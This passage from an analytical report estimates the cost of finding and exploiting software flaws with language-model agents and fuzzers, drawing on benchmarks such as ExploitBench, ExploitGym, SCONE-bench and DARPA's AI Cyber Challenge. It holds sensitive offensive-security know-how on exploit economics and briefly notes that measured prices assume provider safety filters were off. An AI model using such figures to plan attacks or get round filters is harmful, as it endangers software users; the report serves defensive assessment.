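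Antiproof reportedly reproduced the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw for $0.46. This figure has the same problem as the $50 run, because it covers only the place that contained the flaw. The detectors had flagged 4,118 places in OpenBSD, and nobody could have paid to check only the right one without already knowing the answer.

### The dispute over small models

In April, Stanislav Fort, the founder of AISLE, argued in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that finding flaws depends more on the surrounding system than on having the strongest model. He gave eight inexpensive models the function containing a FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had showcased, along with an explanation of which data came from the network. All eight recognized the flaw, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens. A 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was harder, and only one of the eight fully explained it.

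Commenters in *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* objected that isolating the code removes most of the search. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* states that the models also received hints and a description of the flaw. Fort mentions giving them only the function and its context in the detection test, although he supplied more details when he asked about exploitation. He also acknowledged that the experiment did not test searching a whole codebase.

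False alarms were a bigger problem. When Fort gave six of the models the patched function, they still reported a vulnerability in 12 of 18 runs. At that rate, scanning a program with 10,000 safe functions and one flawed one would produce about 6,700 false alarms, which would cost almost $1.5 million to review at the $219 per check assumed earlier for Firefox. A freshly patched function looks unusually suspicious, so the rate on ordinary code should be much lower. But even a 1% rate would produce 100 false alarms, which would cost about $22,000 to review.

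To answer the objection about searching, Fort scanned whole operating-system kernels in *System Over Model*. His scanner, nano-analyzer, gives each file to a small model, which writes a briefing on the file and then looks for flaws. Several rounds of review follow, in which the model can search the rest of the code. Fort ran it on about 35,000 FreeBSD files using GPT-5.4-nano. This scan, a similar one of OpenBSD and all his benchmark tests cost under $100 in total.

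Hundreds of FreeBSD findings passed the automatic review. Fort examined the 30 to 40 highest-ranked ones with the help of coding assistants, and several were real bugs. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one and agreed to fix it. The project's security team was still investigating another, a 26-year-old memory error, when Fort published. At $219 per check, reviewing 35 findings would cost about $7,700, at least 77 times the cost of running the model.

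In a separate test, Fort gave nano-analyzer the file containing Anthropic's FreeBSD flaw to see whether it could find the flaw. He argues that a full scan would give the same result because the scanner processes each file independently. That argument is reasonable for detection, but in a full scan the flaw would also have to rank above hundreds of other findings before anyone looked at it.

The scanner's extra steps reduced false alarms. With the isolated function, the three models that appear in both of Fort's experiments found the flaw in all nine runs and raised false alarms on the patch in four of nine. With the full scanner and the whole file, they found the flaw in six of nine runs and raised one false alarm. Fort also tried nano-analyzer on 15 OpenSSL vulnerabilities that AISLE had found with its main system, and it reliably detected only a handful.

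clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested* describes an independent test of nano-analyzer on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open-weight models. Of the 30 findings that survived the review with Gemma 4 31B, 29 were false alarms. The one real defect was not the flaw Anthropic had reported. The smaller gpt-oss-20b flagged that flaw but then discarded it as uncertain.

Repeating the runs gave different results. Gemma found the known flaw in all 17 further scans of the relevant file, and gpt-oss-20b kept it in 11 of 14 further reviews. To reduce false alarms, clearbluejar added a step that made the model check whether an attacker could reach each suspected flaw. This step cut Gemma's 30 findings to five, and it kept the known flaw in all five trials in which clearbluejar supplied it. The experiments cost about $12 in total.

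These results support Fort's claim that cheap models can find real flaws without anyone pointing them to the right function. They do not show that cheap models find the same range of flaws as Mythos, or that they cost less in total once the work of sorting the results is included. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) adds evidence of capability but not of cost. In it, a researcher reports finding zero-days with a custom harness and models that included the open-weight GLM 5.1.

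A more expensive model can be worth its price if the buyer wants serious flaws. Carlini and colleagues ran Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview once on each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source projects. In the two least serious of five categories, Opus produced roughly 250 to 275 crashes and Mythos produced 595. Mythos cost five times as much per token, so if both models used the same number of tokens, each of these crashes cost about twice as much with Mythos. But Mythos also produced ten results in the most serious category, full control over what a program runs next, while Opus produced none.

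### Checking can cost more than searching

According to Carlini and colleagues, all 112 reports in the Firefox campaign described real bugs, thanks to the memory-error detector. Mozilla still had to decide which bugs threatened its users, and then fix them. It accepted only 22 as vulnerabilities.

When a tool can't automatically prove that its findings are real, checking them can cost hundreds of times as much as the search. Smith (2026), in *Triaging AI Scanner Output Costs 400x More Than Running the Scan*, describes a report in which the security vendor Contrast Security estimates that scanning two million lines of code costs about $315 in tokens and that sorting through the results costs $128,000, or about 730 hours of work at $175 an hour. Markovic (2026), in *AI AppSec tools agree on just 5% of security findings*, reports that the same vendor found little agreement between tools. The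 tools could be finding different real flaws or producing different false alarms, and a buyer would have to check the findings to know which.

The next table adds a $219 human check to each finding from four of the campaigns. It takes Anthropic's "several dozen" as 40.

| Campaign | Model bill | Findings | Model cost each | With a human check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, OpenBSD | Under $20,000 | About 40 | $500 | $719 |
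| depthfirst, FFmpeg | About $1,000 | 21 | $48 | $267 |
| Revelio, seven projects | $300 | 19 | $16 | $235 |
| Antiproof, 50 projects | $2,828 | 510 | $5.55 | $225 |

The most expensive finding costs 90 times as much as the cheapest in model fees, but only about three times as much when the cost of a human check is added to each. If a reproducible attack let a reviewer finish in a few minutes, the check might cost $20, and the ratio would be about 20 to 1.

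### Which figures are out of date

Newer models have already made some of these prices out of date. The tokens that cost $20,000 in the OpenBSD campaign would cost about $6,400 at Mythos 5.2's November prices. Repeating the campaign could cost even less if the newer model needed fewer tokens or runs.

The price of reproducing known flaws has fallen further. Sonnet 4.5's 2025 trials on CyberGym come to about $67 per flaw reproduced. In October 2026, Lu and Chen reported $1.07 per flaw for DeepSeek-V4-Pro in the best harness they tested. They used only ten tasks and a different procedure, so the ratio does not reliably measure progress, but $67 is no longer a sensible estimate of the cost per flaw.

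Counts also go out of date quickly. In late November, *AI to ROI Metric* (Buchanan, 2026) still cited VulnCheck's count of 26,153 findings and 202 fixes in Anthropic's open-source program. Anthropic's own tally from the start of that month showed about three times as many patches.

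## What it costs language-model agents to build exploits

A flaw that crashes a program may be of little use to an attacker who wants to control the machine. It might let them change only a few bytes of memory, in a program with several protections. Some place code and data at unpredictable addresses. Others confine the program to a sandbox, so taking it over gives no access to the rest of the machine. Building an exploit means getting past these protections, sometimes by combining several flaws.

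*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) describes building exploits as the step in N-day attacks that depended most on scarce expertise. It cites a 2020 Mandiant analysis in which 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit.

Sean Heelan's *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* explains that agents suit exploit development because they can practice on their own copy of the target, where failures alert nobody, and a simple automatic test shows whether an exploit works. Using more tokens therefore lets an agent try more approaches. Heelan is less sure about later stages of an attack, which take place inside someone else's network, where one mistake can end the operation.

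### Known flaws in Linux and Windows

In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues gave Claude Mythos Preview a list of 100 known memory flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The model picked 40 that looked exploitable. For each, it tried to write an exploit that would give an ordinary user full control of the machine, and more than half of the attempts succeeded. Anthropic published the cost of two of them. One took half a day and cost under $1,000, and the other, which needed a second flaw, took under a day and cost under $2,000.

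These two prices exclude failed attempts. If all 40 attempts had cost $1,500 on average and 21 had succeeded, each success would have cost about $2,900. Carlini and colleagues chose the two exploits to demonstrate the model's ability, so a typical success may have been cheaper. Both exploits rely on a setting that most hardened machines disable. In a few of its Linux attempts, the model referred to published accounts of how to exploit the flaw.

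Xiao and colleagues reduced the risk of such recall by testing models on 21 Windows kernel flaws from January and February 2026, after every model's training data ended. The agents had the compiled program from before and after the patch and partial reconstructions of the code, but no source code. Each model made three attempts per flaw. The table shows the results for Mythos Preview.

| Outcome | Flaws | Total model cost | Cost per flaw |
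|---|---|---|---|
| Crash on demand | 18 of 21 | About $2,200 | $122 |
| Full control from an ordinary account | 8 of 21 | $15,700 | $1,963 |

Gaining full control of the system cost 16 times as much per flaw as crashing it. Opus 4.8 could crash it with 15 of the flaws but never gained full control.

Xiao and colleagues do not state whether the $15,700 includes failed attempts. If it covers all 63 attempts, the average attempt cost $249 and the cost per exploited flaw was $1,963. If it covers only the eight successful attempts, and the other 55 cost as much on average, the cost per exploited flaw was about $15,500.

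These prices don't include finding targets, delivering the exploit or avoiding detection, which an attacker also has to do. But an exploit can be ready before the patch is released. In a similar test on the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, Mythos Preview built its first exploit in just under an hour, from a fix that Mozilla had published 18 days before releasing the patched browser. It exploited eight of 18 flaws, compared with two for Opus 4.8. These exploits worked only on the engine, so an attacker would still have to get past the browser's other defences.

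### The $2.83 proof of concept

In July, Quantro Security announced a much lower cost in a company press release, *The $3 Exploit* (2026). Agents had turned known flaws into verified exploits for a median of $2.83 and 11 minutes each, according to the release. Callahan (2026), in *The $3 Exploit*, reports that the agents succeeded with 2,183 of the 3,029 flaws they tried, or 72%.

Quantro's agents produced proofs of concept, which demonstrate that an input triggers a flaw. Each input had to set off a signal that Quantro had specified in advance. The signal had to stay off when the same input was run on the patched program, and when a harmless input was used. Passing these checks is good evidence that the flaw is real and that the agent can trigger it, but it does not show that an attacker could control a well-protected machine or that any real target is exposed. The sample also consisted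 largely of open-source software that is easy to run in an isolated test environment, so it probably contained few targets as hard as the Windows kernel.

The median cost of a successful run can also be far below the expected cost per success. Suppose the successful runs cost $5 on average and the 846 failures cost $20 each. The cost per success would then be $12.75, even if the median successful run cost $2.83. The $2.83 covers only computing. Another company, Loginsoft, verified 998 of the results, but Quantro describes it as a partner in the study, so the check was not fully independent.

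Cheap proofs of concept have not yet led to a comparable number of attacks. VulnCheck (2026) found the first evidence of real exploitation for 495 flaws in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the number of flaws published. Some attacks go unnoticed and others come later, but the gap between 1.4% and Quantro's 72% is far too large to treat a proof of concept as a likely attack.

### ExploitBench and the steps between crash and control

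*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measured how far agents get between triggering a flaw and controlling a program. It used 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome and many other programs, with its normal protections on. The agent received the patch for each flaw and had up to 300 turns. Automatic checks tested for 16 capabilities, grouped into five tiers. Each model had three runs per flaw, and the table counts a flaw if any run reached the stated outcome.

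| Model | Average cost per run | Triggered the flaw | Some control inside the sandbox | Some control beyond the sandbox | Ran the attacker's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | $203.93 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | $51.40 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Opus 4.7 | $29.56 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $28.04 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 5.1 | $6.49 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Haiku 4.5 | $0.81 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

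The 123 runs with Mythos Preview cost about $25,100, or $1,394 for each of the 18 flaws it fully exploited, counting the failed runs. The cost varied greatly between flaws. On one, all three runs succeeded at a median cost of $43.

GPT-5.5's runs cost about $6,300 without fully exploiting any flaw. With Codex, OpenAI's own harness, its runs cost about $10 each, or roughly $1,230 in total, and fully exploited one flaw. The cost per exploited flaw is therefore close to Mythos Preview's, but an estimate based on one success is very uncertain. Spending more on GPT-5.5 might only exploit the same flaw again, whereas $25,100 spent on Mythos Preview produced exploits for 18 different flaws.

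Lee and Brumley also tried a version in which the harness reminded agents to test their work and keep going. This raised Mythos Preview's average cost to $298.59 per run and lowered the number of fully exploited flaws to 16, at about $2,300 each. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two versions together exploited 21 flaws. The second set of runs therefore added three flaws for about $36,700, or $12,200 each.

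Lee and Brumley limited turns because a cost limit would penalize models with expensive tokens. This makes sense for comparing skill, but an attacker has to pay those prices. The attacker's costs also depend on how they buy access. Lee and Brumley connected directly to the providers and paid the cached price for nearly all repeated input, which halved the cost per run compared with an intermediary that did not support caching.

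More turns might not have helped the weaker models, because Lee and Brumley note that they often stalled with much of their allowance left. They also state that each step takes about ten times as many turns as the one before, but their figures do not support this. In its successful runs, Mythos Preview gained its first capabilities inside the sandbox within about 40 turns, had further control there by turn 60 and ran its own code between turns 110 and 200.

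For comparison, Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for one of these flaws against the current version of V8. Claiming that reward, or attacking a real user, could take more than the benchmark requires. ExploitBench does not test whether an exploit works when the software's exact version is unknown, evades security products or does anything useful once it has control.

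### ExploitGym and its two-hour limit

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of targets. The benchmark contains 898 known flaws, with 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. For each flaw, the agent received an input that triggered it and had two hours to gain unauthorized control. In the main experiment, the agent had one attempt per flaw, with the standard protections turned off.

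Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 flaws and Opus 4.6 on 15. Carlini and colleagues had found a similar gap on Firefox, where Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts and Mythos Preview produced 181 in a repeat of the experiment. Wang and colleagues do not give a cost for Mythos Preview. For the other models, the last column below is the average cost of a run multiplied by 898 and divided by the number of successes.

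| Model | Successes | Average cost of a successful run | Average cost of all runs | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | $22.99 | $34.55 | $259 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | $12.20 | $25.43 | $423 |
| Opus 4.7 | 7 | $8.64 | $3.40 | $436 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | $8.56 | $9.02 | $675 |
| Opus 4.6 | 15 | $8.08 | $21.76 | $1,303 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | $3.75 | $6.39 | $1,435 |

If only successful runs are counted, GPT-5.5 is the most expensive model and GLM-5.1 the cheapest. When failed runs are included, GPT-5.5 is cheaper than GLM-5.1. Its cost is lower still for an attacker who does not care which flaw gives them control. GPT-5.5 gained control on 210 tasks, often through a flaw other than the intended one, at about $148 each.

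These prices are for an attacker with no safeguards to overcome. With OpenAI's default filters on and an ordinary prompt, GPT-5.5 failed every task, usually because the filters stopped it before it could use a tool.

The two-hour limit did not equalize spending. Average costs per run ranged from $3.40 to $34.55, partly because Opus 4.7 often classified a flaw as unexploitable early and stopped after an average of 14 minutes. The limit also favors models whose providers respond quickly. When Wang and colleagues raised the limit to six hours, Opus 4.6 gained almost nothing after the first 30 minutes, but Mythos Preview kept finding new exploits well after the second hour. Its 157 successes are therefore a lower bound on what it could exploit with more time and money.

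### Putting a price on a protection

An evaluator could measure the value of a protection by running the same tasks with it on and off, using the same model, harness and budget. The factor by which it raises the attacker's cost is:

cost factor = cost per success with the protection / cost per success without it

Suppose 100 runs without a protection cost $30 each and produce 20 exploits, or $150 per exploit. With the protection on, 100 runs cost $35 each and produce four, or $875 per exploit. The protection would then multiply the attacker's cost per exploit by about 5.8.

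dyb, in *Attacker Work Effort Finally Has a Unit*, a blog post from August 2026, states that there is essentially no peer-reviewed figure of this kind for any protection. The post proposes using ExploitGym, which allows evaluators to switch individual protections on and off.

Wang and colleagues ran part of this experiment by rerunning the tasks on which each model had succeeded, this time with standard protections on. If the average cost per run stayed the same, and the models would not have succeeded on any other tasks with protections on, then dividing the original number of successes by the number in the rerun gives the cost factor.

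| Target | Mythos Preview, off → on | Cost factor | GPT-5.5, off → on | Cost factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs | 107 → 25 | 4.3 | 71 → 10 | 7.1 |
| V8 | 38 → 17 | 2.2 | 27 → 3 | 9.0 |
| Linux kernel | 12 → 3 | 4.0 | 22 → 8 | 2.8 |
| All | 157 → 45 | 3.5 | 120 → 21 | 5.7 |

The protections on V8 raised GPT-5.5's cost about ninefold but only about doubled Mythos Preview's. GPT-5.4's successes fell from 54 to three. The four weakest models no longer succeeded at all, so the experiment gives only a lower limit on how much the protections raised their costs. Some of these counts are very small, but they suggest that the cost increase from a protection depends on which model the attacker uses.

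The estimates are probably too high in one respect, because some tasks that succeeded once would have failed on a second attempt even without protections. In ExploitBench, Mythos Preview typically succeeded in two of three runs on the flaws it could exploit. If the same were true here, repeating its 157 successful tasks with the protections still off would have produced about 105 successes, and the overall factor would be 2.3 instead of 3.5. But runs may take longer with protections on, which would raise the factor. A proper measurement would repeat every task several times in both settings and add up the full cost of each. Switching one protection at a time would also show which ones add the most cost.

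Heelan came close to such a test in January 2026, when he asked agents to exploit a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small JavaScript engine, under six combinations of protections and goals. A budget of 30 million tokens per run, about $30 with Opus 4.5, was enough for all but the hardest case. GPT-5.2 solved that case in a run that cost about $50, or closer to $150 including the other agents running in parallel. Because the goals and models changed along with the protections, these prices don't show how much the protections alone multiply the cost. QuickJS is also at least ten times simpler than the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox.

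Carlini and colleagues distinguish protections that make an attack tedious from those that impose a hard barrier. They expect models to weaken the tedious kind, because a model can work through many dull steps quickly. The cost factor of such a protection should therefore fall as models improve. A hard barrier would stop the attack at any budget, but researchers cannot conclude from an experiment with no successes that a protection is a hard barrier, because it may just be very expensive to overcome.

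### Smart contracts, where revenue is measurable

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that can hold and transfer money without a person approving each payment. A flaw in one can let an attacker take the money directly, so researchers can run an exploit on a simulated copy of the blockchain and measure how much money it takes.

Xiao, Killian and colleagues built SCONE-bench, a benchmark of 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. With up to eight attempts per contract, ten models together exploited 207 of them and took $550 million in simulated funds. A real attacker would also have to pay to search contracts with no exploitable flaw, which the benchmark excludes, so these results do not show that the attacks would have been profitable.

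To include that cost, the team scanned 2,849 recent contracts in October 2025, none of which had known flaws. They had filtered these from 9.4 million, keeping only contracts for actively traded tokens with public source code and at least $1,000 available for trading. GPT-5 examined each contract once.

| | Total | Per exploited flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Model cost, at $1.22 per contract | $3,476 | $1,738 |
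| Simulated revenue | $3,694 | $1,847 |
| Difference | $218 | $109 |

The scan made a profit of about 6%. It found two flaws, worth about $2,500 and $1,200, and neither alone would have covered the cost of the scan. With only two successes, the 95% confidence interval for the cost per flaw is about $480 to $14,000. A second scan of similar contracts could easily lose money.

Revenue also depended on timing. The more valuable flaw would have brought in nearly $19,000 in June, when more money was available. A real attacker exploited the other flaw four days after the agent found it and took about $1,000. How much an exploit earned depended mainly on how much money the contract held, and was not meaningfully related to any measure of complexity the team tested.

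The $218 excludes the cost of building the scanner and converting stolen cryptocurrency into usable money. The simulated agent also started with a million units of the blockchain's currency, while a real attacker would have to obtain any capital an exploit needed.

Better filtering could make a scan much cheaper, because almost all of the money went on contracts where the agent found nothing. The team also reports that the median number of tokens per successful exploit fell by 70% over four generations of Claude models. It concludes that the same budget would buy about 3.4 times as many exploits, but this does not follow for a scan like this one, because only two of the 2,849 runs succeeded and shortening those would barely change the total. Newer models would make such a scan much cheaper per exploit only if they also shortened failed runs or found flaws that GPT-5 had missed.

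In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues updated the benchmark with 12 contracts whose exploitation became public after 1 January. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 within eight attempts each and took $35 million in simulation, about $15 million more than the next-best model. The researchers reported no costs, and every contract again had a known exploitable flaw. The $35 million therefore measures how much the model could take from vulnerable contracts, but not whether searching for them would be profitable. Testing this would require another scan of contracts with no known flaws, like the one in October 2025.

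## Comparing the methods on equal terms

The campaigns described so far searched different software, in different years, for findings at different stages. The AI Cyber Challenge allows a fairer comparison because every team searched the same programs with the same budget and could choose how to divide it between fuzzing and language models. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the contest from 2023 to 2025.

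### The final of August 2025

Seven teams reached the final, where their systems worked for about 143 hours without human help. The organizers set 53 challenges based on real open-source projects. Only 48 counted towards the score, and these contained 63 planted flaws. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on models. A system could score points by submitting a proof of vulnerability (an input that triggers the flaw), a patch, a verdict on whether a code-analysis warning was valid, or a bundle linking submissions about the same flaw.

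Trail of Bits, the security company that came second, published what each team spent. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, a 2026 study by Zhang, Park and colleagues, gives the number of submissions, excluding duplicates, and the share that were correct. The last two columns combine these figures.

| Team | Computing | Models | Points | Cost per point | Correct proofs | Cost per correct proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
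| Team Atlanta | $73,900 | $29,400 | 392.8 | $263 | 43 | $2,400 |
| Trail of Bits | $18,500 | $21,100 | 219.4 | $181 | 28 | $1,410 |
| Theori | $20,300 | $11,500 | 210.7 | $151 | 34 | $940 |
| All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain | $63,200 | $12,200 | 153.7 | $490 | 28 | $2,690 |
| Shellphish | $54,900 | $2,900 | 135.9 | $425 | 28 | $2,060 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | $38,700 | $1,100 | 105.0 | $379 | 41 | $970 |
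| Lacrosse | $7,100 | $600 | 9.6 | $800 | 1 | $7,700 |

Trail of Bits lists $751 per point for Lacrosse, but the two parts of Lacrosse's bill add up to about $7,700, which gives $800.

The teams spent $359,000 in total, including $82,000 on models, according to Carney's award ceremony slides in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*. More than three quarters of the money therefore went on ordinary computing. The share spent on models ranged from 3% for 42-b3yond-6ug to 53% for Trail of Bits.

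Cost per point is a poor guide to the cost of finding flaws, because a proof earned at most two points, while a patch earned up to six and a bundle up to seven. 42-b3yond-6ug built its system around conventional fuzzing and used models only for supporting jobs such as writing starting inputs. It came sixth, partly because it lost most of its patch points to a software bug, but it scored second-highest for discovery. Its cost per correct proof was almost the same as that of Theori, whose system relied heavily on agents. Both figures include spending on everything else the systems did, so they are upper limits on the cost of each proof.

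### What the $152 counted

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives an average cost of about $152 per "competition task" and compares this with bug bounties, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. Carney's slides define the figure as the cost per "task success", meaning a proof, a patch, a verdict on a warning or a bundle, so it is not the cost per challenge or per flaw.

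At $152 each, $359,000 would pay for about 2,360 successes. Zhang and colleagues' published submission counts imply only about 430 correct submissions (203 proofs, 99 patches, 91 bundles and just under 40 verdicts). The cost per success depends heavily on which of these count as successes.

| What counts as a success | Number | Cost each |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA's successes, as implied by $152 | 2,360 | $152 |
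| Correct submissions of any kind, without duplicates | About 430 | $830 |
| Correct proofs, counted separately for each team | 203 | $1,770 |
| Distinct planted flaws found by any team | 54 | $6,650 |
| Distinct planted flaws patched by any team | 43 | $8,350 |

Duplicates could explain the gap between 430 and 2,360. Lacrosse's system sent more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw, and the rules did not reduce a team's accuracy score for correct duplicates. If DARPA counted them all, one team's duplicates lowered the average cost considerably. Alternatively, DARPA may have divided only the model bill by the number of successes. At $152 per success, the $82,000 model bill would cover about 540 successes, which is between the 430 correct submissions and the study's total of 590. Outsiders cannot check either explanation until DARPA releases the contest data, which AIxCC's *Data Explorer* lists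 as "coming soon".

The comparison with bug bounties is misleading. A company usually pays a bounty once, for a real flaw that nobody has reported before. The figure of $6,650 per distinct flaw is closer to a bounty, but it overstates what a single buyer would pay because seven systems searched the same code and often found the same flaws. It also excludes the real flaws that the systems found by chance. DARPA reported 18 of these, and Zhang and colleagues later reported 25. Including those 25 lowers the cost to about $4,500 per distinct flaw.

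DARPA later paid the finalists for finding real flaws. Cybersecurity Dive reports that they had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 widely used projects by March 2026, and that DARPA awarded them $830,000, an average of $10,000 per vulnerability. That average is what DARPA paid, not what the finalists spent, and the awards also covered human work with the projects' maintainers.

None of these figures includes the cost of building the systems. The seven finalists each received $2 million to spend on their systems in the year before the final, for a total of $14 million. Spread over 54 flaws, that would add about $259,000 to the cost of each flaw. The systems are now open source, so a new user would not have to pay this cost.

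### Which component found what

Zhang and colleagues also ran ordinary parallel fuzzing, without a language model, on the planted flaws. They repeated the test three times and counted a flaw if any run found it. Fuzzing found 34 of the 63 flaws, and the teams' systems found 22 that it had missed. If the teams found 54 in total, they must have missed two that fuzzing found. Longer runs or a different fuzzer might have found more.

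The study credits language models with most of the 22 additional flaws. Nearly every team started from a similar fuzzing setup, and only a few had improved it without models. Some of these flaws required inputs in a complicated format, and others lay behind checks that randomly changed inputs almost never pass. Fifteen of the 22 were in challenges that showed the systems a recent change to the code, which greatly narrows the search. The study did not test the models' contribution by switching off components one at a time, because the systems were too large and expensive to rerun.

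*FuzzingBrain V2* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a successor to the system that came fourth, with and without each of its two fuzzers. One fuzzer runs in the background across the whole program, and the other concentrates on places a model flags as suspicious. The complete system found 36 of the final's 40 flaws in C programs. Without the background fuzzer it found 35, but took about twice as long per flaw. Without the model-directed fuzzer it found only 19, and none of the 12 that the researchers had classed as hard. In the complete system, the background fuzzer found 21 of the 36 flaws first, so crediting each flaw to the fuzzer that found it first would greatly overstate how much the system depends on the background fuzzer.

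A model can also help a fuzzer without producing every input itself. *From Documentation to Zero-day Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a fuzzer for PDF readers that cost $61 to $92 in model use, depending on the model, and generated at least three test files per second. Having a model write the files directly cost $76 to $175 and took more than a minute per file.

### How far crashes decided the scores

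Team Atlanta scored nearly 80% more points than the runner-up. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the gap between teams came from how reliably their systems kept running. Trail of Bits and Theori competed well at first but stopped making progress around the middle of the final, likely because of a Wireshark-based challenge that needed about a terabyte of disk space. Lacrosse's main scheduling machine ran out of memory and never recovered. Even the winning system failed on every challenge from one Java project.

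Teams that spent more on models generally finished higher, and Trail of Bits describes models as "money well-spent". But a system that crashes stops both spending on models and scoring points, so reliability could explain part of this pattern. Theori also lost second place to Trail of Bits because of a penalty for inaccurate submissions. The final is therefore good evidence of what whole systems cost to run, but weaker evidence of whether a dollar finds more flaws when spent on fuzzing or on models.

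### One table across studies

In November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described a much larger search. In one run, an OpenAI model found 948 flaws in the Linux kernel that let an ordinary user take full control of the machine, and wrote patches for them. *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the agents built a working exploit for each flaw. *Look Here, Then Decide* (De Wachter, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost at $1,213,430, or $1,280 per flaw. *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that about a third of the flaws were already under public discussion. If those are not counted as new, the cost rises to about $1,920 per new flaw.

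The table below compares this run with the contest and the campaigns from earlier sections. Ranges reflect uncertainty about the amount of computing or its price.

| Method | Year | Target | Stage | Cost per finding | Labor included | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic execution (MergePoint) | 2014 | 33,248 Debian programs | Distinct crash | $0.28–$1.39 | No | Crash |
| Symbolic execution (MergePoint) | 2014 | 33,248 Debian programs | Working exploit | $22–$107 | No | Successful exploit |
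| Fuzzing (Google) | 2016–2020 | Chrome and open-source projects | Bug | $300–$1,500 | No | Crash or error detector |
| Fuzzing (Google) | 2016–2020 | Chrome and open-source projects | Potential vulnerability | $1,200–$5,800 | No | Crash or error detector |
| Fuzzing and models (AI Cyber Challenge) | 2025 | 63 planted flaws | Proven flaw | $6,650 | No | Crash or error detector |
| Fuzzing and models (Sheng and colleagues) | 2026 | 40 of the same flaws | Proven flaw | $50 | No | Error detector |
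| Agents (Revelio) | 2026 | Seven long-fuzzed projects | Validated vulnerability | $16 | No | Memory-error detector |
| Pattern detectors and agents (Antiproof) | 2026 | 50 projects | Demonstrated attack | $5.55 | No | Attacker's gain in a test environment |
| Agents (Mythos Preview) | 2026 | OpenBSD | Reported finding | About $500 | No | Review by another agent |
| Agents (Opus 4.6) | 2026 | Firefox | Accepted vulnerability | $1,680 | Yes, assumed | Error detector, then Mozilla |
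| Agents (Mythos Preview) | 2026 | V8, known flaws | Working exploit | $1,390 | No | Automatic capability checks |
| Agents (OpenAI) | 2026 | Linux kernel | Exploited and patched flaw | $1,280 | No | Full control of the machine |

The highest cost in the table is more than 20,000 times the lowest, but these costs cannot be used to rank the methods. Even the two rows that cover the same planted flaws differ in cost by a factor of more than 130. Sheng and colleagues told their system which fuzzing program and error detector would reveal each flaw, whereas the contest systems had to try many combinations. Sheng and colleagues also used newer models and did not ask their system to write patches. Their $50 appears to cover only model use, while most of the contest's $6,650 was spent on machines.

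### How the ranking changes with the stage

MergePoint is by far the cheapest method if a distinct crash counts as a finding, but it loses some or all of that advantage if findings are counted at a later stage.

| Stage | MergePoint | Antiproof | Revelio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash or demonstrated flaw | $0.28 | $2.33 | $16 |
| Working exploit or demonstrated attack | $22 | $5.55 | Not measured |
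| Flaw fixed by maintainers | $20 | Not available | $30 |

Antiproof costs eight times as much per demonstrated flaw as MergePoint does per crash, but only a quarter as much per successful attack. This is because only about one in 77 of MergePoint's crashes led to an exploit, while more than two in five of the flaws that Antiproof demonstrated led to an attack. The two define success differently. MergePoint's exploits gave the attacker control of a program, while Antiproof also counted smaller gains, such as reading a secret.

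The last row is less certain because it divides each total bill by the number of fixes at the time of publication, which depends on how quickly maintainers responded. At the higher estimate of MergePoint's computing, all its costs rise fivefold, and Revelio becomes cheaper per fix.

The ranking also depends on who needs the finding. A software maintainer comparing Revelio with MergePoint would look at the cost per fix, where the difference is small and could favor either method. An attacker would look at the cost per exploit, but only for software that potential victims use.

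### Corrections for a fair comparison

A fair comparison would start with how hard the target is. MergePoint could draw its exploits from any of thousands of programs, whereas the Mythos Preview agents searched only OpenBSD, which Anthropic describes as "known primarily for its security". So the cost of about $500 for a finding there does not show that agents are worse value than symbolic execution. In Antiproof, the same method cost $1.26 per demonstrated attack on one program and $153 on another, a 120-fold difference that is larger than many of the gaps between methods.

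Earlier fuzzing also makes flaws more expensive to find by removing the easy ones. Revelio's 19 vulnerabilities had all gone undetected through at least five years of fuzzing. De Wachter and colleagues instead favored projects with little known fuzzing. Their system used a small model, running on three desktop machines, to rank suspicious functions in more than 4,000 projects, which led to 187 confirmed memory flaws. They describe the search as cheap, but their efficiency claims exclude the checking done by stronger coding agents and human reviewers.

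In the AI Cyber Challenge, organizers planted new flaws in old code. OSS-Fuzz had already tested many of the projects, but no fuzzer had tested them with the planted flaws, which helps explain how ordinary fuzzing could find 34 of the 63. The organizers also made some flaws easy for fuzzers to find, to test how well the systems wrote patches. The result is useful for a developer who wants to test new code, but much less so for someone searching old code for flaws that years of fuzzing have missed.

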